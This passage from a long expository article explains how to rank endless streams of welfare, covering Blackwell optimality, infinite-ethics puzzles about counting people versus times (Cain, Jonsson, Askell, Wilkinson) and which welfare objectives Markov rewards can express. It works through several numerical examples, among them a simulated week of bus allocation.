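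The guarantee establishes that a good enough discount factor exists, but not which one it is. If c is 1.01, the second route is better only when γ is above about 0.98, so an agent trained with a factor of 0.95 would choose the first. As c falls towards 1, the threshold rises towards 1. At exactly 1, the first route is best for every discount factor. A tiny error in measuring a reward can therefore change which discount factors favour the second route, or whether any do.

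*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) studies Blackwell optimality for an agent that has to learn the rewards and transitions from experience. In its opening example, one policy averages 2 per step in the long run and can collect an immediate reward of 3. The other averages 2 + θ, where θ is an unknown number near 0. The first policy is better if θ is exactly 0, because of the immediate reward, but the second has the higher average if θ is even slightly positive. The agent cannot prove from any finite amount of data that θ is exactly 0.

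To deal with this, their algorithm treats policies as tied when their estimated averages are close enough, then compares them by the next standard. The margin for a tie shrinks as data accumulate. If every state can be reached from every other, the probability that the algorithm recommends a wrong policy falls to zero, whether the goal is average, bias or Blackwell optimality.

Knowing when to stop learning is harder. Boone and Tuynman prove that, for all three goals, a learner can certify its answer in finite time only if exactly one policy passes a step-by-step test. Roughly, a policy passes if no change of action at any state would raise the long-run average, or raise the bias while leaving the average the same. In the example with θ equal to 0, the algorithm will eventually settle on the right policy but can never confirm that it is right.

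Blackwell optimality has also found a use in training language models. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to define a model that is as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate alternatives, gives the shortest answers. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 when it is complete, so an answer that takes n steps is worth γⁿ. The table compares three policies:

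| Policy | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% correct, 1,000 steps | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 90% correct, 100 steps | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 80% correct, 10 steps | 0.72 | 0.79 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent sacrifices accuracy for speed. At 0.999 and every higher factor below 1, it prefers the accurate policy that takes 100 steps. Without discounting, the two accurate policies would tie. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) studies agents whose objectives account for risk as well as expected reward.

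### An agent that can always wait

When a problem has infinitely many states, there may be no best policy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that can produce one unit of value now, or wait and produce two units at the next step, three at the step after that, and so on. Once it produces anything, no further value is possible.

An agent that stops at step 100 produces 100 units, and one that stops at step 101 produces 101. Whatever step the agent plans to stop at, a later one is better. But if it reasons this way at every step, it never stops and produces nothing, which is the worst possible result. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the agent stops with probability p at each step, it produces 1/p units on average, so a smaller p is always better unless p is 0, in which case the agent never stops and produces nothing.

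Overtaking, catching up and the discounted limit all correctly rank later stopping above earlier stopping and put waiting for ever last. But a correct ranking isn't enough here, because no plan is best. Long-run average reward does worse. Every plan averages 0, so the agent is indifferent between producing a million units and producing none.

A fixed discount factor γ gives a best time to stop, but that time depends on the factor. The best step is 9 or 10 when γ is 0.9, and 99 or 100 when γ is 0.99. No plan stays optimal as γ approaches 1, so no plan is Blackwell-optimal. Discounting also doesn't always give a best time to stop. If the available value doubles with each step, its discounted value still grows by 80% per step when γ is 0.9, so the agent should again always wait.

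This doesn't contradict the guarantee for finite problems, because the value on offer is part of the state and can grow without limit. If it stopped growing at 1,000 units, the problem would be finite, and a Blackwell-optimal agent would wait until step 1,000 and then stop.

One response is to aim for a result that is good enough. Suppose 50 units would be enough. The agent may then stop at step 50, but it may also wait, since waiting leaves at least as much value within reach. The same is true at every later step, so an agent that makes only permissible choices can wait forever and end up with nothing. The encyclopedia entry suggests judging whole strategies instead of single acts. "Stop at step 50" and "stop at step 80" are then both acceptable, but "always wait" is not.

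The agent also has to stick to its strategy. When step 50 arrives, waiting one more step would still produce more, so an agent that reconsiders from scratch will abandon the plan. A designer can prevent endless waiting by setting a deadline or capping the value that counts. The agent will then wait until it reaches that limit, so the limit determines how long people wait for any benefit.

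## In an endless future, should we count people or times?

The criteria for ranking endless streams work on any sequence of values, so an evaluator still has to decide whether the values belong to times or to people. With plain sums, the choice is harmless in a finite world, but in an endless one it can reverse a ranking. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, illustrates this with a case called Ordeal. One person is born in each period, and each life has a bad period followed by a better one:

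| Person | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 4 | Ω | Ω | 2 |
| 2 | Ω | −8 | 16 | Ω | 8 |
| 3 | Ω | Ω | −32 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | Ω | Ω | Ω | −128 | 128 |
| Total for the period | −2 | −4 | −16 | −64 | |

Person 4's second period, worth 256, falls at time 5, and the pattern continues forever. Every life is well worth living, but total welfare is negative in every period.

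Ordeal is better for everyone than a world in which the same people live at the same times but always have welfare 0, so it ranks higher under Pareto over people. But it is worse at every time, so it ranks lower under Pareto over times, and no ranking of the two worlds can satisfy both principles.

Ordeal is a version of a thought experiment from an earlier paper, Cain (1995), also called *Infinite Utility*. Cain imagined infinitely many immortal people at fixed places throughout an infinite space. A sphere one foot across appears and grows by one foot a year. We choose whether the people inside it suffer while those outside are happy, or the reverse. In both cases, everyone's welfare at any moment is at one of two fixed levels.

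If the people inside the sphere suffer, at any time only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy. But the sphere grows and eventually reaches everyone, so each person is happy for a while and then suffers forever. If the people inside are happy, each person suffers for at most a while and is then happy forever. Cain thinks we should clearly choose the happy sphere, although the suffering sphere has more welfare at every moment.

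### What drives the conflict?

Cain's sphere contains infinitely many people with endless lives, and the stakes in Ordeal grow without limit. The conflict largely disappears if we rule out both features. Suppose that at most N people are alive at once, that lives last at most L periods, and that momentary welfare stays within B of zero. We can then add up welfare as far as some time T in two ways:

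Total by date: all the welfare that anyone has in periods 1 to T

Total by birth: the lifetime welfare of everyone born in periods 1 to T

The total by birth includes everything in the total by date, because anyone who lives before the cut-off was also born before it. It also includes whatever the people already born will have after T. They can live for at most L − 1 further periods, with at most N of them alive in each, so this remainder contains at most N(L − 1) cells of the grid. Each cell is within B of zero, and therefore

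| total by birth − total by date | ≤ N(L − 1)B

The limit doesn't depend on T. Each policy has its own remainder, so when two policies are compared, the running difference by date and the running difference by birth are never more than 2N(L − 1)B apart. If one policy's lead by date rises above that amount and stays there, that policy also leads by birth. The two methods can therefore give opposite rankings only if the running difference stays within this range.

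For example, suppose a world never has more than 10 billion people, nobody lives beyond 100 years, and each person's welfare in any year is between −10 and 10. Twice the bound is then 2 × 10 billion × 99 × 10, or 19.8 trillion. A policy that gives 10 billion people one extra unit each per year gains 10 billion units a year, so it must be ahead by both methods after at most 1,980 years. In most cases the two methods would agree much sooner.

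The methods can still disagree when the stakes stay small. Suppose one person is born in each period and everyone lives for two periods. Compared with a world where welfare is always 0, a policy gives person 1 welfare of 3 and then −4, and gives everyone born later 3 and then −3. The period totals are 3, −1, 0, 0, …, so the running total by date is 2 from time 2 onwards. The lifetime totals are −1, 0, 0, …, so the running total by birth is always −1. The policy is an improvement by date, even though it harms person 1 and benefits nobody, because the running total at any date includes the newest person's gain but not their later loss.

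All three limits are necessary. Ordeal has short lives and at most two people at a time, but no limit on momentary welfare. Lives can also be good while periods are bad if each life is longer than the last. Suppose the first person has one period at −1.1 and then two at 1, the next has two at −1.1 and then four at 1, and so on. Each person's bad periods coincide with the previous person's good ones. Every life is good overall, but the total for every period from time 2 onwards is −0.1.

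### Population growth

The remaining limit is on the number of people alive at once, and steady growth breaks it. Suppose every life consists of one period at −1 and one at +1.5, and the number of births doubles each period:

| Born at | People | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Total of their lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | Ω | Ω | 0.5 |
| Time 2 | 2 | Ω | −2 | 3 | Ω | 1 |
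| Time 3 | 4 | Ω | Ω | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Time 4 | 8 | Ω | Ω | Ω | −8 | 4 |
| Total for the period | | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | |

Each life is worth +0.5, but young people in their bad period always outnumber older people in their good one. If births multiply by g each period, the total for period t, from the second onwards, is

1.5gᵗ⁻² − gᵗ⁻¹ = gᵗ⁻²(1.5 − g)

This is negative whenever g is above 1.5. Growth this fast has the same effect as a discount factor below 2/3, which made the same life count as a loss when we discounted years.

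If births stopped after time 4, the eight people born then would still have their good period, worth 12 together. The total by date would rise from −4.5 to 7.5, the same as the total by birth, so the two totals keep disagreeing only if the population keeps growing.

Cain's published example of growth, The Headache, is more extreme. The population starts with one person and triples every month, and everyone lives for 80 years and one month. In one world, people have no headache in their first month and a constant headache for the rest of their lives. In the other, they have a headache only in their first month. If a month without a headache counts as +1 and a month with one counts as −1, each life totals −959 in the first world and +959 in the second. But at least two thirds of the population are always in their first month, so the first world has the higher total in every month.

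Much slower growth can produce the same conflict. Suppose a population grows by 1% a year for ever, and everyone lives to at least 50 and gives up 1 unit of welfare at age 20 to gain 1.2 units at age 50. Every life improves by 0.2 units. But at any time there are about 35% more 20-year-olds than 50-year-olds, because the 20-year-olds were born after 30 more years of growth, so their total losses exceed the 50-year-olds' total gains.

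### An uncertain end

The conflict can arise even without an endless future. *Utilitarianism and the Moral Significance of an Individual* (Cain, 2005) describes an infinitely long street whose immortal residents have a disease that causes permanent headaches. One person's headache starts in the first year, two people's in the second, four people's in the third, and so on. A cure will arrive when a particular radioactive atom decays. Until then, we can either delay every headache by a year or limit each one to a year.

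Suppose the cure arrives after three years. Without our help, seven people would suffer a total of 11 years of headache. The delay reduces this to 4 years, and the one-year limit reduces it to 7 years. Whenever the cure arrives, the delay prevents more total suffering than the limit does, by one year for each year the disease lasts. But the atom has a half-life of 47 billion years, so the limit will probably spare the first person billions of years of pain, while the delay spares each affected person at most one year. The other residents' prospects improve in the same proportion, so Cain thinks we should choose the limit.

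Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, study a general conflict of this kind between two principles: that whatever is better for everyone is better overall, and that whatever is sure to turn out better is better. On Cain's street, the limit gives everyone better prospects, but the delay is sure to produce the better total.

The conflict again depends on growth. If the yearly chance of a cure is q, the disease lasts 1/q years on average, so the limit spares the first person 1/q − 1 years. If q is below 1/2, this is more than the one year that the delay spares. But the disease is then more likely than not to persist each year, while the number of new patients doubles, so the expected number of patients is infinite even though the actual number will be finite.

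### Three kinds of basic unit

Philosophers call the things that have welfare, such as people or times, "locations" of value. Peter Vallentyne proposed ranking actions by overtaking, with totals added up over time, and Cain's cases were a reply. Vallentyne later wrote that counting people is closer to the spirit of traditional utilitarianism. Jonsson reports that Broome, Nick Bostrom and Amanda Askell also take people as the basic units.

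Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, uses two worlds, Balmy and Blustery, to defend counting people. Each has infinitely many islands with four people on each. In Balmy, three of the four are happy on every island, and in Blustery only one is. The same people live in both worlds, but on different islands. Infinitely many of them are happy in both worlds, infinitely many are happy only in Blustery, and infinitely many are unhappy in both. Nobody is worse off in Blustery and infinitely many people are better off, although every island has fewer happy people. Askell concludes that Blustery is better, because ethics is about how people fare, not how welfare is spread across space and time.

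In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson (2020) takes positions in space and time as the basic units. To compare two worlds, we choose a starting point, grow a sphere in space and time around it, and add up the differences in welfare between the worlds inside the sphere at each size. In the simplest version of this view, called expansionism, one world is better if the sum eventually stays in its favor as the sphere grows, whichever starting point we choose.

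Jonsson proposes a third unit, "people at times". A person at a time is whoever is born at that time, just as "the next president" is whoever wins the election. The unit's welfare is that person's lifetime welfare. In Ordeal, whoever is born at each time has a good life, so Ordeal is better than a world where welfare is always 0. Jonsson's proposal avoids Cain's objection to counting times, but it still puts lives in order. Comparing totals by birth, as we did above, is one way to apply it.

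Jonsson bases this unit on Parfit's No Difference View. Many policies affect who will be born, because they change when people meet and have children. On Parfit's view, we should judge such a policy as we would if the same people existed either way. We can then treat the person born in a given period under one policy as the counterpart of the person born in that period under another.

### Depletion and Cycles

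Jonsson tests the units on two choices about the future. In both, one person lives in each period, lives don't overlap, and no one exists under both options.

| Case | Option | Lifetime welfare of successive people |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Conserve a resource | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, … |
| Depletion | Use it up | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
| Cycles | Mostly good periods | 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, … |
| Cycles | Mostly bad periods | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, … |

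If we count times or people at times, conserving the resource is better. The running difference is −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, so conservation is ahead from the fifth period onwards. In Cycles, the running difference is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, …, so the world with mostly good periods is better.

Pareto over people does not rank either pair, because it compares only worlds that contain the same people. Jonsson points out that the other principles in the literature that count people cannot rank the options in Depletion either. We could give people welfare 0 in the world where they don't exist. Conservation then gains 2 for each of its infinitely many people and loses 1 for almost everyone in the other world. If we list these people in pairs, one from each world, the running difference grows by 1 with each pair. If we list nine people from the depleted world for every one from the conserved world, it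 falls by 7 with every ten people. The result therefore depends on the order in which we list people, and nothing about the people themselves makes one order correct.

Another idea is that a world is better if almost everyone in it has higher welfare than people in the other world. But then a world with ten people in each generation at welfare 2.1 would be better than one with a billion in each generation at welfare 2, which a total utilitarian would find hard to accept. Averaging welfare across the whole world doesn't solve the problem either because, as *Infinite Ethics* explains, if the world is already infinite in the relevant way, human action can change neither its average welfare nor its sum.

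A defender of people as the basic units could restrict the rule about higher welfare to cases like Depletion. Jonsson replies that we would then need to explain why these cases are special. The natural explanation is that our choice only happens to change who exists, and this leads back to Parfit's view and to people at times.

### Why most endless worlds cannot be ranked

In Cycles, the problem goes deeper than a missing rule. Askell proves that if infinitely many people are better off in one world and infinitely many are better off in the other, neither world can be better and they cannot be equally good. The result also covers worlds with different people or partly overlapping populations. It follows from four assumptions:

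- Pareto over people is true.
- The relation "at least as good as" is transitive: if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- For any two worlds, there are two others with the same pattern of lives and welfare but with the people rearranged.
- Rearranging the people in the same way in both worlds does not change how the worlds compare.

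The last assumption is a form of impartiality. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) points out that a condition of this kind is compatible with Pareto over people. But indifference to every rearrangement of welfare within a single endless world conflicts with Pareto over both people and times.

Wilkinson's example Firing Line makes the argument easier to follow. Infinitely many people stand in a line. Under option 1, every second person dies, and under option 2, every fifth person dies. Survivors have welfare 1, and the pattern repeats every ten people:

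| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Call people 5, 15, 25, … the fives. They survive only under option 1. Call people 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, … the evens, leaving out multiples of ten. They survive only under option 2. A simplified version of the proof has three steps:

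1. Let each of the fives change places with one of the evens. Both groups are infinite, so we can pair them off with nobody left over. The same places in the line are fatal as before. Call the resulting worlds 1* and 2*. They must compare with each other as options 1 and 2 do.
2. The fives now survive only in 2* and the evens only in 1*. Everyone is therefore as well off in 1* as under option 2, and as well off in 2* as under option 1. By Pareto over people, 1* is exactly as good as option 2, and 2* is exactly as good as option 1. If option 2 were better than option 1, then 2* would be better than 1*, so option 1 would be better than option 2. The same contradiction follows if option 1 is better, so neither is.
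3. The options could still be equally good. To rule this out, repeat the exchange but leave person 5 in place. There are still enough fives to trade places with all the evens. Person 5 survives in 1* but not under option 2, so 1* is better than option 2. Person 5 dies in 2* but not under option 1, so option 1 is better than 2*. If options 1 and 2 were equally good, 1* and 2* would be too, and option 2 would be better than itself.

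Askell accepts that such worlds are incomparable and argues that rejecting any of the four assumptions would be highly undesirable. But Askell thinks the result raises serious puzzles about which actions are permissible, and not only for consequentialists. Wilkinson instead rejects Pareto over people. Many ordinary choices might benefit some of infinitely many future people and harm others. A moral theory that cannot rank the outcomes of these choices would be little help. Wilkinson also thinks that killing every second person is plainly worse than killing every fifth, and even more plainly worse than killing every 99th.

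### The costs of counting positions

The judgement about Firing Line depends on how densely the deaths occur along the line. Wilkinson's own example, The Shuffle, shows that density can change without affecting anyone's welfare. Infinitely many dancers stand in single file, and every second dancer has welfare 1. In another dance, the same people have the same welfare but stand in a different order, so that only every fourth position has a dancer with welfare 1. The first dance is better under Pareto over positions, but no dancer would have any reason to care which one we choose.

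Counting times can also give a strange result for a single endless life. Askell discusses an example from Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero in which Dan's life has no first or last day, and his welfare rises by 1 every day. Daniela's life follows the same pattern one day behind. Compared day by day, a world that contains only Dan is always ahead by 1 of a world that contains only Daniela. Yet the two lives contain the same levels of welfare in the same order, and Hamkins and Montero think we should be indifferent about which one we live.

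Counting positions doesn't automatically avoid incomparability either. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a family celebrates Christmas every year for ever and can either stay where it is or move to a new address, where its celebrations would be just as happy. As the sphere grows, it reaches the old and new locations of each Christmas at slightly different times. The difference between the two running totals keeps returning to zero without staying there, so the simplest version of expansionism cannot rank the two futures, although they seem equally good.

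In an example closer to real decisions, Rita can watch television or finish a paper that will lead a policymaker to save k people. Her choice also affects who is born and what happens to them for the rest of time, with random gains and losses. The running difference between the outcomes starts at k and then changes by random amounts. However large k is, the difference keeps returning to zero with probability 1, so the simplest version of overtaking cannot rank the outcomes. Wilkinson proposes a stronger version to deal with these cases. Jonsson's choice of units would not help, because simple overtaking has the same problem when we add up lives by date of birth.

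Relativity is a further problem for adding up welfare in order of time. Cain describes two endless series of events. Each event in the first is worth +1, while the second starts with an event worth −1/2 and continues with events worth −1 each. For one observer, each event in the first series happens at the same time as the matching event in the second, so the running total is always +1/2. For an observer moving at a different speed, the second series begins one step earlier, so the running total is always −1/2. Whether it is right to cause these events would then depend on the observer. *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* addresses this problem. Ord extends the hyperreal method to welfare spread through infinite space, but says it would need substantial further development to work in a physically realistic universe.

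### The Freezer

Counting welfare by Jonsson's "people at times" conflicts with Pareto over people in one of Askell's thought experiments. A freezer contains infinitely many embryos. We can thaw them in any order, and each will become the same person whenever we thaw it. They will live one at a time on a small island, where conditions are either good (welfare 2) or poor (welfare 1). In state A, every second period is good, and in state B, only every fourth period is.

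| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A: welfare | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| State A: embryo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| State B: welfare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| State B: embryo | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 2 |

In state B, embryo 1 and all the even-numbered embryos get the good periods. Embryo 1 is better off than in state A and nobody is worse off, so state B is better under Pareto over people. But in every period, whoever is born in state A is at least as well off as whoever is born in state B, and half of the even-numbered periods are better in state A, so state A is better under Jonsson's view.

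Jonsson replies that Pareto over people also has an odd consequence here. If the island stays in state A and we thaw the embryos in the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 7, 4, 9, 6, …, embryo 1 moves from a poor period to a good one and everyone else has the same welfare as before. By Pareto over people, the new order is therefore better, although conditions on the island haven't changed. Those who count people often object to methods in which the order of lives matters, and Jonsson thinks this objection is hard to maintain if reordering lives can improve the world.

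The reply is only partly convincing. Someone who counts people can say that order doesn't matter in itself, and that the new order is better because embryo 1 benefits. The case is strange because embryo 1 benefits without leaving anyone else worse off. On an island that lasted for only eight periods, giving embryo 1 a good period would mean taking one from somebody else. With an endless supply of good periods, each person who loses one can have a later one.

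Askell's original version of the case is harder for Jonsson. Suppose one policy creates three people in each generation, with welfare 1 each, while another creates the same people one per generation, with welfare 2 each. The first policy has the higher total in every generation (3 instead of 2), but the second is better for every person. After 100 generations, the totals are 300 and 200. For the first 300 people, they are 300 and 600. Adding up each generation's lifetime welfare would favour the first policy, although it is worse for everyone. Jonsson's definition covers only one birth per period, and he leaves larger populations for later work.

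### Combining people and times

In *Infinite Utilitarianism*, Luc Lauwers and Vallentyne defend a weak form of Pareto for locations of any kind. Jonsson notes that they don't choose between people and times. Cain suggests using both. If one action is better for each individual, we should choose it. If comparing individuals doesn't settle the matter, we can compare running totals over time. Cain thinks this works well for a growing sphere in a universe of mortals. Whichever action we chose, infinitely many people would have good lives and infinitely many would have bad ones, so it seems better to confine the suffering to the sphere.

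But applying running totals wherever Pareto over people gives no answer can produce a cycle of rankings. This happens in Firing Line if person 5 stays in place. Option 2 is better than option 1 because fewer people die along any long stretch of the line. Option 1 is better than 2* because person 5 is better off and everyone else is equally well off. 2* is better than 1* for the same reason that option 2 is better than option 1, and 1* is better than option 2 because person 5 is better off. Wilkinson notes that it seems safe to follow Pareto over people when only finitely many people have different positions in the two worlds.

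In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) argue that when we can affect only a finite part of an infinite world, we can reason as if only that part existed. A plain sum then gives the same total whether we add by people or by times, as in any finite grid of people and times.

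## How can a learning agent be given a whole-life objective?

Most whole-life objectives, apart from the plain total, require an agent to record people's past welfare. This makes them hard to combine with standard learning algorithms, which rely on Markov rewards. A designer therefore has to find out whether a Markov reward can express the objective and, if it can't, what else the agent needs.

### Goals that a Markov reward can express

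Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a preference between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They prove that a Markov reward with a suitable discount factor can represent a goal exactly when the goal satisfies five axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, which the earlier theorems about rankings also used. The other three are:

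- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the histories.

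The first four are the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty. They imply that each history has a numerical value u and that a lottery is worth the average value of its outcomes. They already guarantee a reward of some kind, since the designer can reward the agent at every step with the change in u. But that change may depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom gives u the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

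where r(t) depends only on the step t.

Giving priority to people with worse lives violates the fifth axiom. Suppose one unit of welfare goes to either Ines or Tom at each step, and the designer wants to maximise L, the sum of the square roots of their lifetime totals. A history in which Ines gets one unit is as good as one in which Tom does. If both histories instead begin with an extra step in which Ines gets a unit, the first gives Ines 2 and Tom nothing, for a score of √2 ≈ 1.41, and the second gives each 1, for a score of 2. The difference in value was 0 and is now 0.59, but 0 multiplied by any factor γ(t) is still 0. The momentary score M, which takes the square root at each step, is 2 for both extended histories and satisfies the axiom.

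A bonus for lives that improve and a penalty for each new life also violate the axiom, unless the state contains the records described earlier.

Floors on people's expected lifetime welfare can violate independence instead. Suppose a designer wants the highest total welfare, provided that one tenant's expected lifetime welfare doesn't fall below a minimum. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, there are three possible outcomes:

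| Outcome | Total welfare | Tenant's welfare relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | −1 |
| Y | 1 | −1 |
| Z | 0 | +1 |

An even lottery between X and Z meets the minimum on average, while Y alone doesn't, so the designer prefers the lottery. If each option is then mixed half and half with Z, both mixtures meet the minimum, but the one with Y has an average total of 0.5 and the other has only 0.25. The designer now prefers the mixture with Y, and this reversal violates independence.

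Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an even simpler task that no Markov reward can express. There are two states and two actions, and the agent must take turns, using each action in exactly one state. Suppose a controller can heat one of two flats each morning and one each evening, and the designer accepts any routine that heats each flat once a day. Let m₁ and m₂ be the rewards for heating flat 1 or flat 2 in the morning, and e₁ and e₂ the discounted rewards for heating them in the evening. The acceptable routines earn m₁ + e₂ and m₂ + e₁ each day, and the unacceptable ones earn m₁ + e₁ and m₂ + e₂. The two acceptable routines have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

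The designer could choose one acceptable routine and reward it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if the policy always takes the same action in a given state. But they point out that learning rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

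Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a task and environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on batches of 200 random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward could express some of the tasks, and the proportion of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to choose a reward in advance.

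Skalse and Abate study agents that receive several rewards at once, such as one for each person. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on their expected returns only if it matches a ranking by some weighted sum of those returns. No single Markov reward can therefore capture the goal of maximising the worst-off person's return, unless the same person is worst off under every policy. Even with one person, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another reward's return.

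Environments shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, are an exception. The state then reveals the whole history, so the final reward can be any function of that history. Most remedies for the limits of Markov rewards add some of the past to the state, which brings an ordinary environment closer to this case. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which keep track of selected past events, can express some policy rankings that Markov rewards cannot. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes recent work that adds a running total, or "stock", so that an agent can aim to keep a return within a range. An agent can also be given several rewards that are kept separate. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), any set of acceptable policies can be characterised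 by some list of Markov rewards, as long as the policies don't choose at random.

### Four ways to combine people, times and chances

An objective for many people in an uncertain world involves three operations: adding over time, averaging over possible outcomes, and combining people's costs with some function C. Adding and averaging can be done in either order, but applying C before or after either of them usually changes the result. *Welfarist Control Design* therefore distinguishes four criteria. Below, Jₜ is the list of people's costs at step t, and E is the average over possible outcomes.

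| Criterion | Formula | What C combines |
|---|---|---|
| Expected stage | Σₜ C(E[Jₜ]) | People's expected costs at each step |
| Actual stage | Σₜ E[C(Jₜ)] | People's actual costs at each step |
| Expected total | C(E[Σₜ Jₜ]) | People's expected costs over the whole run |
| Actual total | E[C(Σₜ Jₜ)] | People's actual costs over the whole run |

If C is a plain sum, all four agree. The choice of C depends on which comparisons between people the designer can make. A designer who can tell only who is worse off can minimise the largest cost. A designer who can compare the sizes of gains and losses, but not people's overall levels, can add up the costs. If neither comparison is possible, the designer can choose a worst case and multiply the amounts by which people do better than in that case. This product, known as Nash welfare, gives the same ranking even if the unit used to measure one person's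 welfare changes.

The paper illustrates the criteria with a task that two agents must do twice. Each time, a controller either assigns the task to one agent, who bears a cost of 10, or splits it between them, so that each bears a cost of 8. The table shows the scores when C is the largest cost, so lower scores are better.

| Plan | Expected stage | Actual stage | Expected total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
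| Split the task both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Take turns | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Flip a coin each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Flip one coin to decide who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Someone always bears a burden of 10 unless the agents split the task, so splitting is best under the actual-stage criterion. But splitting gives each agent a total burden of 16, while taking turns gives each only 10. The criterion therefore selects a plan that is worse for both agents, which violates Pareto over people.

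Flipping a coin each time scores well on the two expected criteria, because each agent has an expected cost of 5 at each stage. The actual-total criterion also reflects that half the time one agent does the task twice. The largest total is then 20 instead of 10, so on average it is 15. Flipping one coin to decide who goes first avoids this risk.

The criteria also differ in which of Bowling and colleagues' axioms they satisfy. The actual-stage criterion is an ordinary sum of Markov rewards and satisfies all five. The actual-total criterion satisfies the first four but violates temporal indifference. The expected criteria violate independence, which requires a lottery between two equally good options to be as good as either option. When there is a single task to assign, giving it to either agent scores 10, but flipping a coin to decide who gets it scores 5.

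### A week of buses

*Welfarist Control Design* also compares the criteria in a simulated week of bus services. An operator has 13 buses, and basic service uses six in the city and three in a suburb. Each day the operator decides how to use the other four, and it can also reduce the basic service in either zone. Demand is constant in the suburb but switches at random between moderate and high in the city. Each bus in service has a 2% chance of needing maintenance the next day if it runs in the city, or 1% if it runs in the suburb.

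A zone's benefit is the number of travellers multiplied by the reduction in their average wait compared with basic service. Each bus takes an hour to complete its route, so the average wait with n buses is 30/n minutes. One extra bus cuts the wait from 5 minutes to about 4.3 in the city and from 10 to 7.5 in the suburb. Under each of the four criteria, the operator maximises the benefit of whichever zone gains less. The results come from 1,000 simulated runs.

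Under the actual-stage criterion, the operator tries to keep the zones equal every day. City travellers gain more from each bus on busy days, so the operator sends more buses to the suburb on those days to compensate. The other criteria Pareto-dominate this one in benefit accumulated over the week, as in the example of the two agents.

Under both expected criteria, the operator sends more buses to the city on busy days and compensates the suburb on moderate ones. This nearly equalises the zones in a typical week, when about a quarter of the days are busy. If every day is busy, it leaves a large gap because there are no moderate days on which to compensate the suburb. Under the actual-total criterion, the operator adjusts to the gap that has built up so far, and the gap at the end of the week is much smaller in both kinds of week. These results show how the criteria differ when the operator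 knows all the probabilities, but not how easily an agent could learn such plans from experience.

### Linear programs and running totals

If the probabilities of moving between states are known, an agent can calculate the best plan without trial and error. It solves for the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step. These probabilities must satisfy linear conditions. For example, the probability of being in a state must equal the total probability of arriving there from the previous step. Each person's expected cost is also a linear function of these probabilities.

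For the actual-stage criterion, the designer can calculate C for every state and action in advance. Finding the best plan is then always a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. With the expected criteria, C applies to quantities that depend on the unknowns. If C is the largest cost, the designer can still use a linear program by minimising a number z that no person's expected cost may exceed.

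The task example shows how this works for the expected-total criterion. Let pₜ be the probability that agent 1 does the task alone at stage t, and qₜ the probability that the agents split it. The two limits are:

Agent 1: Σₜ (10pₜ + 8qₜ) ≤ z

Agent 2: Σₜ (10(1 − pₜ − qₜ) + 8qₜ) ≤ z

Adding them gives 20 + 6(q₁ + q₂) ≤ 2z. The lowest possible z is therefore 10, and the agents never split the task.

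These methods don't work directly for the actual-total criterion. Whether the controller flips a coin at each stage or flips one coin to set the order, each agent has a probability of 1/2 of doing the task at each stage. The unknowns in the linear program therefore have the same values in both cases, but the actual-total scores are 15 and 10, respectively. The scores differ because of how the second assignment depends on the first, so the controller has to remember who did the task before. For the other three criteria, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the step number.

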